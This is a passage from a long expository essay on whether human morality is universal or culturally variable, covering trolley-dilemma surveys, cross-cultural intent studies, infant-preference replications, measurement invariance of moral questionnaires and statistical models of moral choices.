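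One ethnographer wrote that the !Kung San of southern Africa attach no value to fighting and have no ideal of brave, aggressive masculinity, and that their heroes are healers. Among the Pashtun, adults encouraged children to steal from other houses and admired successful theft as a sign of self-reliance. The Bedouin took pride in stealing an enemy's cattle. Alfano and colleagues treated these as conflicts between values, not as rejections of any of them. Even so, Pashtun and !Kung children would grow up with very different ideas of what a good person does.

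### A grammar of harm

Bloom thought that cooperation might not be the most basic part of morality. He guessed that anyone who punches a stranger in the face will have to answer for it anywhere in the world. Curry and colleagues argued that harm is not a basic category, because people approve of it in punishment and self-defence. This leaves open how people distinguish permissible harm from forbidden harm, and whether they all do it in the same way.

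In *Universal Moral Grammar* (2007), the legal scholar John Mikhail compared moral judgement to language. Native speakers can tell at once that a sentence is ungrammatical, although few can state the rule it breaks. Mikhail proposed that people similarly use moral rules they cannot state. In his account, people who hear about an act first work out what the agent did, what it caused, what the agent aimed to do, and which effects were means to that aim and which were side effects. They then apply the rules. One rule forbids intentional battery. Another, the principle of double effect, sometimes permits an act with a harmful side effect if the good outweighs the harm and there is no better way to achieve the good, but it does not permit using the harm as a means.

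Trolley problems test this theory because they keep the numbers the same while changing how the one person comes to be killed. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch case, a bystander can divert it onto another track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the bystander can stop it only by pushing a large man in front of it. In the loop case, the side track leads back to the five, so diverting the trolley saves them only because it hits a man on that track. The death is a side effect in the switch case, but in the other two cases the plan works only if the trolley hits the man.

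*A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (2007), an early web survey by the psychologist Marc Hauser, Mikhail and others, drew about 5,000 volunteers from 120 countries. About 85 per cent thought it permissible to divert the trolley in the switch case, but only 12 per cent thought it permissible to push the man. Most could not adequately explain the difference, as the comparison with grammar would predict. US investigators later found that Hauser had committed research misconduct in work on monkeys, but their findings did not concern this survey, and other teams have since obtained the same ordering of the two cases.

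Arutyunova, Alexandrov and Hauser (2016), in *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments*, compared Russians with people from the United States, Britain and Canada. Their 659 participants judged cases in which sacrificing one person would save five. Both groups judged harmful actions to be worse than harmful omissions, harm used as a means worse than harm as a side effect, and harm by physical contact worse than harm without it. But men approved of the sacrifice more often than women, younger people more often than older ones, and Western men more often than Russian men, while Russian and Western women did not differ. These results fit the idea that people share moral distinctions but hold them with different strengths, although all the participants came from large, literate societies and answered online.

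In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) presented three dilemmas in ten languages. On average across countries, 81 per cent of participants approved of the sacrifice in the switch case, 72 per cent in the loop case and 51 per cent in the footbridge case. The order was the same in every country, but the percentages varied considerably. Approval was lower in countries where people find it hard to replace their friends and partners. Awad and colleagues suggested that people there have more reason to avoid appearing willing to sacrifice a companion.

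This ordering holds for every country's average, but it does not follow that every individual distinguishes the cases. With approval at 81 per cent for the switch case and 51 per cent for the footbridge case, as few as 30 per cent of people need to have answered the two differently. The other 70 per cent could have approved of both or rejected both. The participants were also not typical of their countries, because they had found their own way to a website about the moral choices of self-driving cars. Approval levels also depend on how researchers ask and on who answers, as illustrated by the difference between 12 per cent approving of the push in 2007 and 51 per cent in 2020.

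The shared ordering may come at least partly from an aversion to hurting people with one's own hands, rather than from the rules Mikhail proposed. Pushing a man involves both muscular force and using him as a means. Bago and colleagues (2022) separated the two in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, with 27,502 participants in 45 countries. In one comparison, the agent either pushes the man off the footbridge or drops him through a trapdoor by pulling a lever. He is a means in both cases, so the principle of double effect gives no reason to judge them differently, but people in Western, Eastern and Southern countries all judged pushing worse. In Western countries, force also mattered more when the harm was a means than when it was a side effect. Elsewhere, the evidence for this interaction depended on which participants the researchers excluded.

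Agreement among countries also doesn't show that the rules are innate. Nichols and colleagues (2016) argued in *Rational learners and moral rules* that a child could infer the difference between doing harm and allowing it from a few examples. If adults mostly scold children for things they did, and rarely for things they failed to prevent, a child can reasonably infer that the rule is about actions. Children everywhere may learn similar rules because they see similar examples.

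At least one of these distinctions is missing in some places. Abarbanell and Hauser (2010), in *Mayan Morality*, presented dilemmas to rural speakers of Tseltal, a Mayan language of Mexico. Like people elsewhere, they judged harm as a means worse than harm as a side effect. But they did not judge harmful actions worse than harmful omissions, although a more educated and less rural Mayan group did. Follow-up questions indicated that they understood the stories and thought actions caused the harm more than omissions did. Mikhail's comparison with language can allow for this, since languages share some principles and have different settings for others. But if any missing distinction can count as a local setting, the hypothesis predicts little until someone specifies which distinctions can vary.

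### How much intent matters

The distinction between deliberate and accidental harm has long been one of the best candidates for a moral universal. ProSocial World's *Are large scale societies outliers when it comes to core elements* lists it among proposed universals, but notes that most comparisons have been of industrial populations and that serious tests must include small-scale societies.

Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues carried out such a test in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions in moral judgment* (2016). They interviewed 322 people in ten communities. Eight were small-scale societies, including Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, Himba herders in Namibia and villagers on the Fijian island of Yasawa, and the other two were Los Angeles and a village in Ukraine. Participants heard about a theft, a physical attack, a poisoning and a violation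 of a food taboo. In some versions the person acted deliberately, and in others by accident or mistake, such as taking someone else's bag thinking it was their own.

People in all ten communities took intent or other mitigating circumstances into account, but to very different degrees. Intent made a large difference in Los Angeles and very little on Yasawa. Communities also differed in which excuses they accepted, such as self-defence or insanity, and for which offences. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the great weight industrial societies place on intent may be a fairly recent cultural development rather than a built-in feature of moral judgement.

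People who give intent little weight may still be able to recognise it. Many people on Yasawa consider it improper to speculate about what others are thinking. McNamara and colleagues (2019), in *Weighing outcome vs. intent across societies*, found that Yasawans normally judged accidents more harshly than failed attempts to do harm. When the researchers first got them to think about thoughts instead of actions, they judged the failed attempts more harshly. They could evidently judge by intent, but a local norm had discouraged it. In the terms of the previous section, this looks like shared machinery with different thresholds, except that a brief exercise could move the threshold.

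Differences in factual belief, like Jon's doubts about charities, could also produce some of the variation. Someone who thinks nobody can know another person's mind has good reason to doubt a story in which the poisoning was an accident. And where everyone shares a water supply, a careless person may be as dangerous as a malicious one.

### Distant and past wrongs

People everywhere might also care less about wrongs that don't affect their own community. Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015) tested this in five small-scale and two large-scale societies in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*. They reasoned that if moral judgement evolved because it helped individuals do well in their own groups, condemning a thief in the next house would be more useful than condemning one in a distant country. Participants judged a set of wrongs, then judged them again supposing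 that they had happened long ago, that they had happened far away, or that a local authority had called them acceptable. Overall, the judgements became less severe, though not equally in every society.

Piazza and Sousa (2016) objected in *When injustice is at stake, moral judgements are not parochial* that most participants still judged the acts wrong whatever the time, the place or the authority's opinion. If ten people rate an act on a five-point scale, and seven keep their ratings while three lower theirs by two points, the average falls by 0.6. A change in the average would then show that some people are parochial, while the typical person regards an injustice as wrong anywhere.

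Fessler and colleagues replied in *Moral parochialism misunderstood* (2016) that they had predicted a reduction in severity, not approval of distant wrongs. Someone can think a theft abroad is wrong and still be less bothered by it. Both sides have a point, since whether people judge an act wrong seems fairly stable across distance, while how strongly they condemn it seems less so. Piazza and Sousa's objection still matters for a claim about universal machinery, because most participants did not show the tendency, even if it appears in every society. But the method could miss weak parochialism in someone who had already given the worst possible rating and wanted to be consistent.

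### Do infants start with moral preferences?

Studies of adults can't separate an inborn tendency from one that every society teaches. Infants have had less time to learn, so developmental psychologists have looked for moral judgement in the first year of life.

Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007), in *Social evaluation by preverbal infants*, showed babies a wooden shape with eyes that tried and failed to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When the babies could reach for either character, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds chose the helper. The preference disappeared when the shape had no eyes and did not seem to have a goal. Many people took this as evidence of an innate moral core, and Hamlin and others later found similar preferences with puppets.

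Scarf and colleagues doubted this interpretation in *Social evaluation or simple association?* (2012). They noticed that the climber bounced happily at the top after being helped, and found that babies preferred whichever character they had seen with the bouncing. Hamlin replied that the climber's eyes did not look steadily up the hill in Scarf's version, so the babies may not have understood what it wanted. A 2018 meta-analysis of many such studies, by Margoni and Surian, estimated that about two-thirds of infants chose the helpful character. That is well below the 26 out of 28 in the original experiment, but still above chance.

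ManyBabies, a network of infant laboratories, later repeated the hill experiment on a much larger scale, with Hamlin taking part. The laboratories used a single procedure, and the network published its analysis plan in advance. The 37 laboratories tested 1,018 infants aged five and a half to ten and a half months, and 567 of them met the criteria for the analysis. About 49 per cent chose the helper, as would be expected by chance. In the version with an inanimate object, 56 per cent chose the character that pushed it up, which was also not reliably different from chance. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* concludes that the preference in this task is weaker than earlier estimates, absent, or slower to develop.

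This result removes the best-known evidence for an innate moral core. It does not refute every infant study, since other tasks use different scenes and some measure where babies look instead of what they reach for. But many of those studies were small, like the original, and this result is a reason to trust them less until other laboratories repeat them on a similar scale. Bloom relied partly on this kind of research when he wrote, in his comment on the cooperation study, that the youngest babies who can be tested find hitting wrong.

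Even a reliable preference for helpers would not have shown moral judgement, because a baby may reach for a helper as a useful companion without thinking that the hinderer did wrong. The absence of a preference is equally hard to interpret, because adaptations can appear well after birth, as adult teeth do. If moral adaptations develop in early childhood, researchers have to distinguish them from the effects of teaching by comparing how children develop in societies that teach different things.

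### Shared concerns in different orders

People in societies all over the world praise behaviour such as helping relatives, returning favours and respecting some form of property. Some distinctions also recur, especially the one between harm as a means and harm as a side effect. The evidence comes from different kinds of study, and it better supports the claim that these patterns of judgement are widespread than the claim that nearly every individual has mechanisms for them.

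Societies vary much more in what people do when their concerns conflict. Curry and colleagues could not measure this, but the ethnographies gave them the impression that some societies put family before group and others did the reverse. They also had the impression that the duty to take revenge was overwhelming in some societies, while peace within the group came first in others. In a comment on the study, the philosopher David Wong gave an example from within Confucianism. Confucius held that a son should not report his father to the authorities for stealing a sheep. Xunzi, a later Confucian, held that a son should follow righteousness rather than his father when the two conflict. Both men valued family and justice, so a coder would record the same values for each, even though they would give the son opposite advice.

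People can also agree on a value and disagree about what it requires. Smith and Kurzban described an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other and then divided the earnings. The player who did more of the work thought it fairer to divide the earnings in proportion to work, and the other player thought an equal split was fairer. Both appealed to fairness, but each favoured the division that paid them more.

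The scope of a rule also varies. A rule against stealing may protect everyone or only members of the group, and a duty to help may apply only within the village. Maria and Jon differ over strangers in this way, since both might do a great deal for their own relatives. To find out how widely people differ in such matters, researchers have to ask many individuals the same questions and check that they all understand the questions the same way.

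## How much do people differ, and can the differences be compared across cultures?

Suppose a psychologist asks people in two countries how well the sentence "I help people in need whenever I can" describes them, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average answer is 3.8 in the first country and 4.3 in the second. People in the second country may be more generous, or they may be equally generous but less shy about praising themselves. Another possibility is that the translator picked a weaker word for "need".

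### Separating the trait from the answer

Psychologists usually deal with this problem by treating each answer as the sum of three parts:

answer = intercept + loading × trait + error

The trait is the quantity researchers want to measure, in this case generosity. The loading is how many points the answer rises when the trait rises by one unit. The intercept is the expected answer from someone at the zero point of the trait scale, which researchers can place wherever is convenient. Error covers everything else, such as misreading the question.

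Suppose that people in both countries have an average trait level of 1.0 and that the loading is 0.8 in both. If the intercept is 3.0 in the first country and 3.5 in the second, the average answers will be 3.8 and 4.3, a gap of 0.5 even though the two populations are equally generous. The difference in intercepts can also hide a real gap. If people in the first country were more generous by 0.625 units, both averages would be 4.3.

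Measurement invariance is the condition that a test relates to the trait behind it in the same way in every group compared. Researchers check it in three steps, each stricter than the one before:

1. Same factors. A factor is a trait that researchers infer from answers that rise and fall together. If the generosity questions form one cluster in both countries and the honesty questions form another, it makes sense to discuss the same two traits in both.
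2. Same loadings. Researchers can then compare how a trait relates to other things, such as whether generosity goes with religious belief more strongly in one country. If the loading were 0.8 in one country and 0.4 in the other, the same difference between two neighbours would look twice as large in the first.
3. Same intercepts. This allows researchers to compare averages.

Researchers can find a deviant intercept only by asking several questions about the same trait. If people in the second country really are more generous, their answers should be higher on all the generosity questions, in proportion to the loadings. If their answers are higher on only one question, something is probably wrong with that question. But if people in one country exaggerate on every question, all their answers rise together, as they would if the trait were stronger, so an invariance test cannot detect the exaggeration.

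### The moral foundations questionnaires

Researchers first measured the five concerns of moral foundations theory, such as care and purity, with the original Moral Foundations Questionnaire. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of personality tests, concludes that the questionnaire seems to work well in Western societies but that evidence for its structure elsewhere is limited. The review cites a test in 27 countries, in which university students answered a short form with four questions for each foundation. The five-factor model failed in each of the first nine countries, where it estimated a correlation above 1 between at least two foundations. Correlations cannot exceed 1, and such an estimate usually means that the questions do not distinguish that many traits. After the researchers revised the model to suit the data, it ran in six of the next nine countries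 but only two of the last nine.

The short form may be part of the problem, since it has only four questions per trait and everyone answered them in the same order. The student sample probably wasn't the cause, because two other questionnaires worked better with the same students. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* reports better results for the short form in 30 societies. Its analysis supported the five factors, but the loadings differed between WEIRD societies (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) and others. The two tests therefore give conflicting evidence on whether people everywhere have five separable concerns. Neither justifies comparing national averages, which requires both equal loadings and equal intercepts.

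Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023), in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, responded to such criticism with a new 36-question questionnaire. They divided fairness into equality (the wish for everyone to have about the same) and proportionality (the wish for people to get what they have earned). The two were only weakly related, with an average correlation of 0.21. The team tested the questionnaire on 3,902 people in 19 nations, using samples balanced by age, gender and political views.

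The same six factors fitted the answers from all 19 nations reasonably well. For the stricter steps, the team used a method called alignment, which allows a few loadings and intercepts to deviate as long as most are about equal across nations. Researchers commonly accept comparisons of averages if no more than 25 per cent deviate. Hardly any loadings deviated, and the table gives the figures for the intercepts.

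| Foundation | Deviant intercepts |
|---|---:|
| Care | 5.3% |
| Proportionality | 11.4% |
| Authority | 16.7% |
| Equality | 21.9% |
| Loyalty | 24.6% |
| Purity | 39.5% |

Care passed easily and purity failed. One of the worst purity questions asked whether people should treat the human body like a temple, which could suggest chastity to one reader and a healthy diet to another. Each foundation has 114 intercepts, from six questions in 19 nations. Loyalty's pass gives little reassurance, because it had 28 deviant intercepts and would have failed with 29.

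Egyptians had the highest national average on five of the six foundations, and Japanese participants had the lowest on five. Egyptians may care more about nearly everything moral, or people in Japan may avoid strong answers, a habit that an invariance test can miss. One way to correct for such a habit is to compare each foundation with the country's own average across all six. Egypt scored much higher than Japan on care (4.38 against 3.03), but its average across all six foundations was also much higher (4.18 against 2.73). Care was therefore 0.20 points above the country's average in Egypt and 0.30 points above it in Japan, which reverses the order. However, this correction also removes any real difference in how much people care about morality as a whole, so neither comparison is clearly right.

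Atari and colleagues also examined how the foundations cluster. In American data, care and equality formed one group and the other four foundations formed another, but in 16 of the 19 nations all six formed a single group. The two broad factors that Zakharin and Bates found to be heritable in twins may therefore describe how moral concerns are organised in some populations but not others.

Later work on the new questionnaire has not settled these questions. *The immorality of too much money*, which used it to study attitudes to wealth in 20 nations, found that answers to the purity questions were less consistent with one another than answers to the care questions. In Argentina and Belgium, consistency was 0.68 for purity in both countries, just below the conventional minimum of 0.70, and 0.86 and 0.88 for care. *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation*,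 which re-analyses answers from trainee teachers in Ghana, describes a continuing dispute about how many factors there are. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* (Musa, Müller and Hopp, 2026) sets out a plan to test a German translation on about 1,200 people, with the analyses fixed in advance.

### Does every comparison have to pass?

Whether questionnaire scores appear comparable across cultures can depend on which statistical test researchers choose. *Measurement invariance of the moral vitalism scale across 28 cultural groups* examines a questionnaire about whether good and evil are real forces in the world. Tests that required exact equality across groups gave only marginal support even for equal loadings (how strongly each item is related to the underlying belief). A test that allowed small deviations supported comparing the groups' averages.

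Some researchers think the requirement is too strict. *Non-invariance an overstated problem with misconceived causes* argues that tests often fail because of the arithmetic of rating scales. Suppose nearly everyone in one country gives the lowest possible answer when asked whether a man may beat his wife. The answers hardly vary, so they cannot correlate strongly with anything, and the question's loading will differ from its loading in a country where opinion is divided, even if people in both countries understood the question the same way.

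A reply, *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2022), objects that this defence treats value scores as formative without enough argument. A formative score is a summary of its parts. For example, income and education make up a person's socio-economic status and are not effects of it. In the factor model, by contrast, the trait causes the answers. If an altruism score only adds up some answers, it may still predict who gives to charity, but it is not evidence that people share a single moral mechanism that is stronger in some than in others.

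*The mismeasure of culture* traces the invariance requirement to worries about fairness in high-stakes tests of individuals. A biased question in an entrance exam can keep an applicant out of university, but the same bias may matter little in a search for a broad pattern across 60 countries. *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* (2025) takes the middle position that invariance is valuable but not strictly necessary for every comparison of groups. This seems right for broad patterns, but when the claim is that people in one country are more altruistic than people in another, an unequal intercept could account for the whole difference.

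### A circle of values

In *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (1994), the Israeli psychologist Shalom Schwartz distinguished ten types of value by the goals behind them, including power, achievement, security, conformity, benevolence (concern for the people close to us) and universalism (concern for everyone and for nature). He arranged them in a circle by how compatible they are. Neighbouring values, such as benevolence and universalism, are easy to pursue together, while opposite ones, such as universalism and power, tend to conflict. Someone who gives great weight to values on one side of the circle should therefore give less to those on the opposite side.

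Schwartz tested the theory with 97 samples from 44 countries. *Cross-cultural evidence of value structures and priorities in childhood* reports that the broad value structures typical of adults were already present among 3,088 children aged seven to 11 in Germany, Italy, Poland, Bulgaria, the United States and New Zealand. The fit varies from place to place. Strack and Dobewall used surveys from 33 countries to re-examine a finding by Schwartz and others that the theory's circle of values fits "somewhat less well in less developed societies". Because these surveys were part of a European programme, they could not show how well the theory fits most of the world's poorer societies.

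The structure constrains people's priorities but doesn't determine them. A banker who puts power first and a nurse who puts universalism first can both fit the circle perfectly, because each gives less priority to what the other values most. The pattern of conflicts between values may therefore be shared, while people's positions on the circle vary. But most of the evidence comes from the answers of whole samples, and the circle may not describe how each person in a sample thinks.

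In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) examined how far people's value priorities differ by country, using three sets of surveys, the largest with 84,887 people in 62 countries. If culture determined values, people within a country should largely agree with each other and differ from people elsewhere. Only conformity showed signs of this pattern. People across countries agreed more than they disagreed about which values matter most, and people nearly everywhere gave high importance to values connected with autonomy, competence and relationships.

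### Differences between countries, between people and within one person

Researchers can estimate how much of the difference in people's scores lies between countries by dividing up the variance, a standard measure of how widely scores are spread. The variance share of countries is the fraction that lies between national averages. The rest lies between people in the same country or between one person's answers on different occasions.

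*Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk et al., 2018) reported such a share for altruism, using the Global Preference Survey of representative samples from 76 countries. The survey measured altruism by asking people how much of an unexpected 1,000 euros, or a similar sum in local money, they would donate, and how willing they were to give to good causes without expecting anything in return. The team chose these questions because they best predicted how people behaved in experiments with real money.

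Only 12.3 per cent of the variance in altruism lay between countries, which means that national averages typically lie about a third of a standard deviation from the world average. A standard deviation is a typical distance between an individual and the world average. Across all pairs of countries, 80 per cent of the differences in average altruism were still statistically significant. The samples were so large that even small differences between averages were easy to detect.

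Even a well-chosen measure of altruism covers only one version of it, so countries can rank differently on different measures. The World Values Survey asks people how much they are like someone who thinks it is important to do something for the good of society. Across 35 countries, average answers to that question correlated only weakly (0.20) with average scores on Falk and colleagues' altruism measure.

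Only part of the remaining 87.7 per cent is due to lasting differences between people. If Jon would donate 50 euros on Monday and 150 on Friday, a one-time survey will count part of that change as a difference between him and Maria. The test-retest correlation, which compares people's answers on two occasions, shows how much of the variance is stable. Falk and colleagues gave 0.5 to 0.6 as typical for single questions like theirs and 0.33 as a very cautious figure. Applied to the whole sample, these figures would divide the variance in altruism as follows.

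| Test-retest correlation | Between countries | Between people in a country | Within one person | Countries' share of stable differences |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.00 | 12% | 88% | 0% | 12% |
| 0.60 | 12% | 48% | 40% | 21% |
| 0.33 | 12% | 21% | 67% | 37% |

The column for within-person variation includes both real changes in generosity and mistakes, which two measurements cannot separate. Even under the most cautious assumption, stable differences between people in the same country are larger than those between countries. So on average, a Kenyan and a Swede chosen at random will differ in altruism only a little more than two Swedes.

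Another way to measure the difference between two groups is by how much their distributions overlap. If both distributions are bell-shaped with the same spread, and their averages are 0.5 standard deviations apart, the overlap is 80 per cent. At 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists call a large difference, it is still 69 per cent. Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018), in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, calculated the overlap for 22 measures of values, trust and moral attitudes in the World Values Survey. It averaged 84 per cent between pairs of the survey's 60 countries, 97 per cent between men and women, and 96 per cent between income groups.

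Some countries overlap far less than the average. On the acceptability of abortion, homosexuality and other sexual or personal matters, Pakistanis' answers overlapped by only 6 per cent with those of the most permissive Europeans, the Dutch and the Swedes. On domestic violence, answers in Rwanda and Sweden overlapped by 28 per cent, although the average Rwandan also judged it more wrong than right.

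Countries also differ much more on some moral foundations than on others. The averages and standard deviations Atari and colleagues published imply that about 14 per cent of the variance in care lies between nations, close to the figure for altruism. For purity it is about 30 per cent, although some of that may come from the deviant intercepts. Whether someone was Christian, Muslim or not religious accounted for even more of the variance in purity, 46 per cent, but only 8 per cent of the variance in care.

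### Why a small country share does not prove a universal morality

A variance share, like heritability, divides up the differences between people and does not measure how much they have in common. So even if countries account for only a tenth of the differences in morality, the rest of morality is not necessarily common to everyone. Suppose that in every country half the population thinks cruelty is wrong and the other half thinks it is fine. The country share would be zero, because all the national averages would be the same, even though neither view would be universal. High overlap between two countries can likewise result from strong disagreement inside both.

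A large share of variance between countries would not disprove a shared mechanism either. If everyone had the same disposition to follow local norms, and the norms differed between two countries, nearly all the variance in their judgements would lie between the countries.

The result also depends on which questions are asked and who answers them. Few people anywhere would object to helping others, so a questionnaire full of such abstract values will make countries look alike. Questions about whom people should help, or whether a daughter may marry without her father's consent, will probably show larger differences. Hanel and colleagues found the smallest overlap on specific sexual and personal matters. National samples also include few hunter-gatherers or remote villagers, so they largely miss communities like those on Yasawa, where people gave intent so little weight.

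People within a country differ much more in these surveys than they would if each culture simply gave its members its own values. For altruism in particular, nationality is a poor predictor of how generous someone is. This result helps support the claim that people everywhere vary along the same scale, but to establish that claim, researchers have to show that the scale means the same thing in each place.

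### Do people have stable moral traits?

Measuring how people differ morally assumes that they have lasting traits. In the 1960s, the psychologist Walter Mischel argued that people's behavior in one situation is a poor predictor of their behavior in another. The philosopher John Doris later used this argument, known as situationism, against the traditional idea that people have general virtues such as honesty or courage.

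One of the situationists' main pieces of evidence was a 1920s study in which Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal. The correlation between different tests of honesty averaged only about 0.23, so a child who copied answers in class might well not steal money. In a later experiment, John Darley and Daniel Batson sent theology students past a man slumped in a doorway. Of those with time to spare, 63 per cent offered to help, compared with 10 per cent of those in a great hurry.

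Single acts can correlate weakly even when the trait behind them is stable. If any two acts correlate at 0.23, a standard formula predicts that the average of ten acts will correlate at about 0.75 with the average of another ten, because averaging partly cancels the effects of particular situations and keeps whatever is constant in the person. Averaging does not help predict a single act, such as whether a particular student will stop for a man in a doorway, and the hurry experiment suggests that such predictions are unreliable.

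The psychologist William Fleeson had people report several times a day how they were behaving. He found that most were outgoing at some times and quiet at others, and that their other traits varied similarly, but each person's average hardly changed from week to week. He therefore defined a trait as a distribution of states, meaning the different levels of the trait that a person shows over time and how often each occurs. His original work was on general personality traits such as extraversion, so moral traits needed separate studies.

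Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 10, Maria's generosity averages 6 and Jon's averages 4, and that both vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 2. If the days are independent and the scores follow a bell curve, Jon will be more generous than Maria on about one day in four, but the chance that his average over a month exceeds hers is less than one in 10,000. A situationist who watched them for a day could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from a psychologist who watched them for a month.

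Moral judgements fluctuate too, even when the situation stays the same. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked people to judge the same acts in trolley-type dilemmas on three occasions, six to eight days apart. Some participants changed their judgements, though people are unlikely to acquire new values in a week. In an earlier thesis, *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren (2020) compared such dilemmas with questions about moral foundations and about the cooperative behaviours studied by Curry and colleagues. Judgements of all three kinds were similarly stable, and the reasons people gave did not easily explain the changes.

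People who want to build moral preferences into AI systems often survey each person only once. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* tested that practice by repeatedly asking participants which of two patients should receive a kidney. In controversial cases, they changed their answers about 10 to 18 per cent of the time. Suppose two people have the same disposition, and each gives an untypical answer 15 per cent of the time. If a researcher asks each person once, their answers will differ about one time in four, and the researcher will record a moral disagreement that does not exist.

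### Could one number measure a person's goodness?

If psychologists can measure compassion and honesty, they might hope to combine such traits into one score. In *The Prospects and Challenges of Measuring a Person's Overall Moral Goodness* (2025), the psychologist Jessie Sun and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel listed four conceptual requirements for a "moralometer", an instrument that would produce such a score. There must be facts about how good a person is overall, and the instrument must identify the right characteristics, weigh them correctly against one another, and apply clearly and consistently across people and times.

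The simplest moralometer would be the question "How moral are you?", answered from 0 to 100. Sun and Schwitzgebel call this a flexible measure because respondents decide what "moral" means. One man might give himself 80 because he always obeyed his parents, and another might do the same because he defied his when they were unjust. Their equal scores would measure different things, which is an extreme form of the problem of invariance.

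With a fixed measure, researchers avoid this by choosing the criteria themselves, such as donating to charity or eating less meat. But the same act can have different moral significance for different people. In one of Sun and Schwitzgebel's examples, someone receives an unexpected $100 and could donate it, but may need it for their children's dental treatment. The altruism question about 1,000 euros has this weakness if researchers treat the answer as a sign of goodness. By fixing the criteria, researchers may also impose their own moral standards on people who have good reasons to live by different ones.

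Even if everyone agreed on the criteria, someone would still have to choose how to weight them. Suppose Maria scores 9 for generosity and 4 for honesty, while Jon scores 5 and 7. With equal weights, Maria is the better person, with an average of 6.5 to Jon's 6. If honesty counts twice as much as generosity, Jon is better, by about 6.3 to 5.7. More data would not settle which weights are right. Even if a factor analysis showed that generous people also tend to be honest, we still wouldn't know how much dishonesty a generous act makes up for.

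There are also practical obstacles. People may rate themselves too favorably, their friends see only part of their lives, and no researcher can follow them everywhere. Sun and Schwitzgebel concluded that overall goodness is much harder to measure than most psychological traits, and they thought narrower traits such as compassion and honesty had the same problems in a milder form. They still accepted that people differ morally in ways that predict how they fare at work and in their relationships.

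We can measure altruism without choosing weights, because we only have to record how much someone would give up for others, not how good that makes them. A psychologist could establish that Maria's altruism weight is 0.5 and Jon's is 0.1 without deciding whether giving away a third of one's income is admirable or unfair to one's family.

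## Do moral traits follow a bell curve?

In 2001 Yudkowsky assumed that quantities such as the strength of an emotion almost always follow a bell curve. If altruism does, there is no gap between selfish people and generous ones. Dean instead expected separate moral types, which he thought frequency-dependent selection had preserved. People could also differ in the methods they use to decide what is right, which neither view covers.

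### Where bell curves come from

The sum of many small, independent influences tends to follow a bell curve, a tendency described by the central limit theorem. If many people each toss 100 coins, about 96 per cent of them will get between 40 and 60 heads, because far more sequences of tosses have similar numbers of heads and tails than have a large surplus of either. Only about one person in 25,000 will get 70 heads or more. If 100 genes and experiences each made a person slightly more or slightly less altruistic, altruism would follow the same kind of curve.

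The theorem applies only if the influences add up and none dominates. If each influence instead makes people give 10 per cent more or 10 per cent less than they otherwise would, their effects multiply, and the result is a lopsided curve with a long tail on the right, like the distribution of incomes. If the typical person gave 4 per cent of their income, people who gave 16 per cent or more would be about as common as people who gave 1 per cent or less.

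One large influence, such as a strict religious upbringing, could divide a population into two groups, but a graph of a moral trait across the whole population might still have only one hump. If the groups are the same size and the trait follows a bell curve with the same standard deviation in each, the graph has two humps only when the group averages are more than two of those standard deviations apart.

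Questionnaire scores are an especially poor guide to how a trait is distributed, because adding up many answers can produce a bell curve even when the trait doesn't follow one. Suppose half a population is generous and the other half selfish, with nobody in between, and everyone answers 20 yes-or-no questions. If generous people have a 60 per cent chance of answering yes to each question and selfish people a 40 per cent chance, the most common score will be 10, and scores will become steadily rarer on either side. A psychologist who saw only the scores would conclude that most people were moderately generous. Some test designers also rescale their results to fit the curve, as designers of intelligence tests do.

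### A bell curve for every weight

Researchers can infer how much weight people give to different moral considerations from the choices they make, instead of adding up their answers. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) does this with data from the Moral Machine, a website that shows each visitor 13 scenarios in which a self-driving car's brakes have failed. In each scenario, the visitor chooses whether the car should swerve or stay on course, which determines who survives. By October 2017, more than 3 million people had given over 30 million answers.

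The team described the survivors of each choice by features, such as how many of them are young, female or doctors. The value of an outcome is a weighted sum of these features:

value = *w*₁ × feature₁ + *w*₂ × feature₂ + …

The probability that a person chooses to swerve depends on *U*, the value of swerving minus the value of staying:

probability of swerving = 1 / (1 + e^(−*U*))

If *U* is zero, the probability is 50 per cent, and it approaches 100 per cent as *U* grows.

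Suppose the car will spare two children if it swerves and three adults if it stays on course. Maria and Jon both give each survivor a weight of 0.5, but Maria adds 0.8 for a child and Jon adds 0.2. For Maria, swerving is worth 2 × 1.3 = 2.6 and staying is worth 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, so *U* is 1.1 and the probability that she swerves is 75 per cent. For Jon, *U* is −0.1 and the probability is 48 per cent.

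The bell curve comes in at the next step. Kim and colleagues assumed that each person's set of weights comes from a multivariate normal distribution, which is a bell curve in many dimensions:

*w*(person) ~ Normal(*w*(group), Σ)

Here *w*(group) is the average set of weights, which the team interpreted as the group's moral norm. Σ, the covariance matrix, is a table of how widely people differ on each weight and how strongly the weights vary together. For example, someone who gives great weight to infants probably also gives great weight to pregnant women, so an answer about one is evidence about the other.

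This is a hierarchical model, because it estimates the individuals and their group at the same time. Thirteen answers are too few to estimate one person's weights reliably, so the model combines them with what it has learned about everyone else. The arithmetic is simplest for a single trait that researchers can measure directly but with some error:

estimate = group mean + *k* × (person's average − group mean)

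*k* = *V* / (*V* + *E*/*n*)

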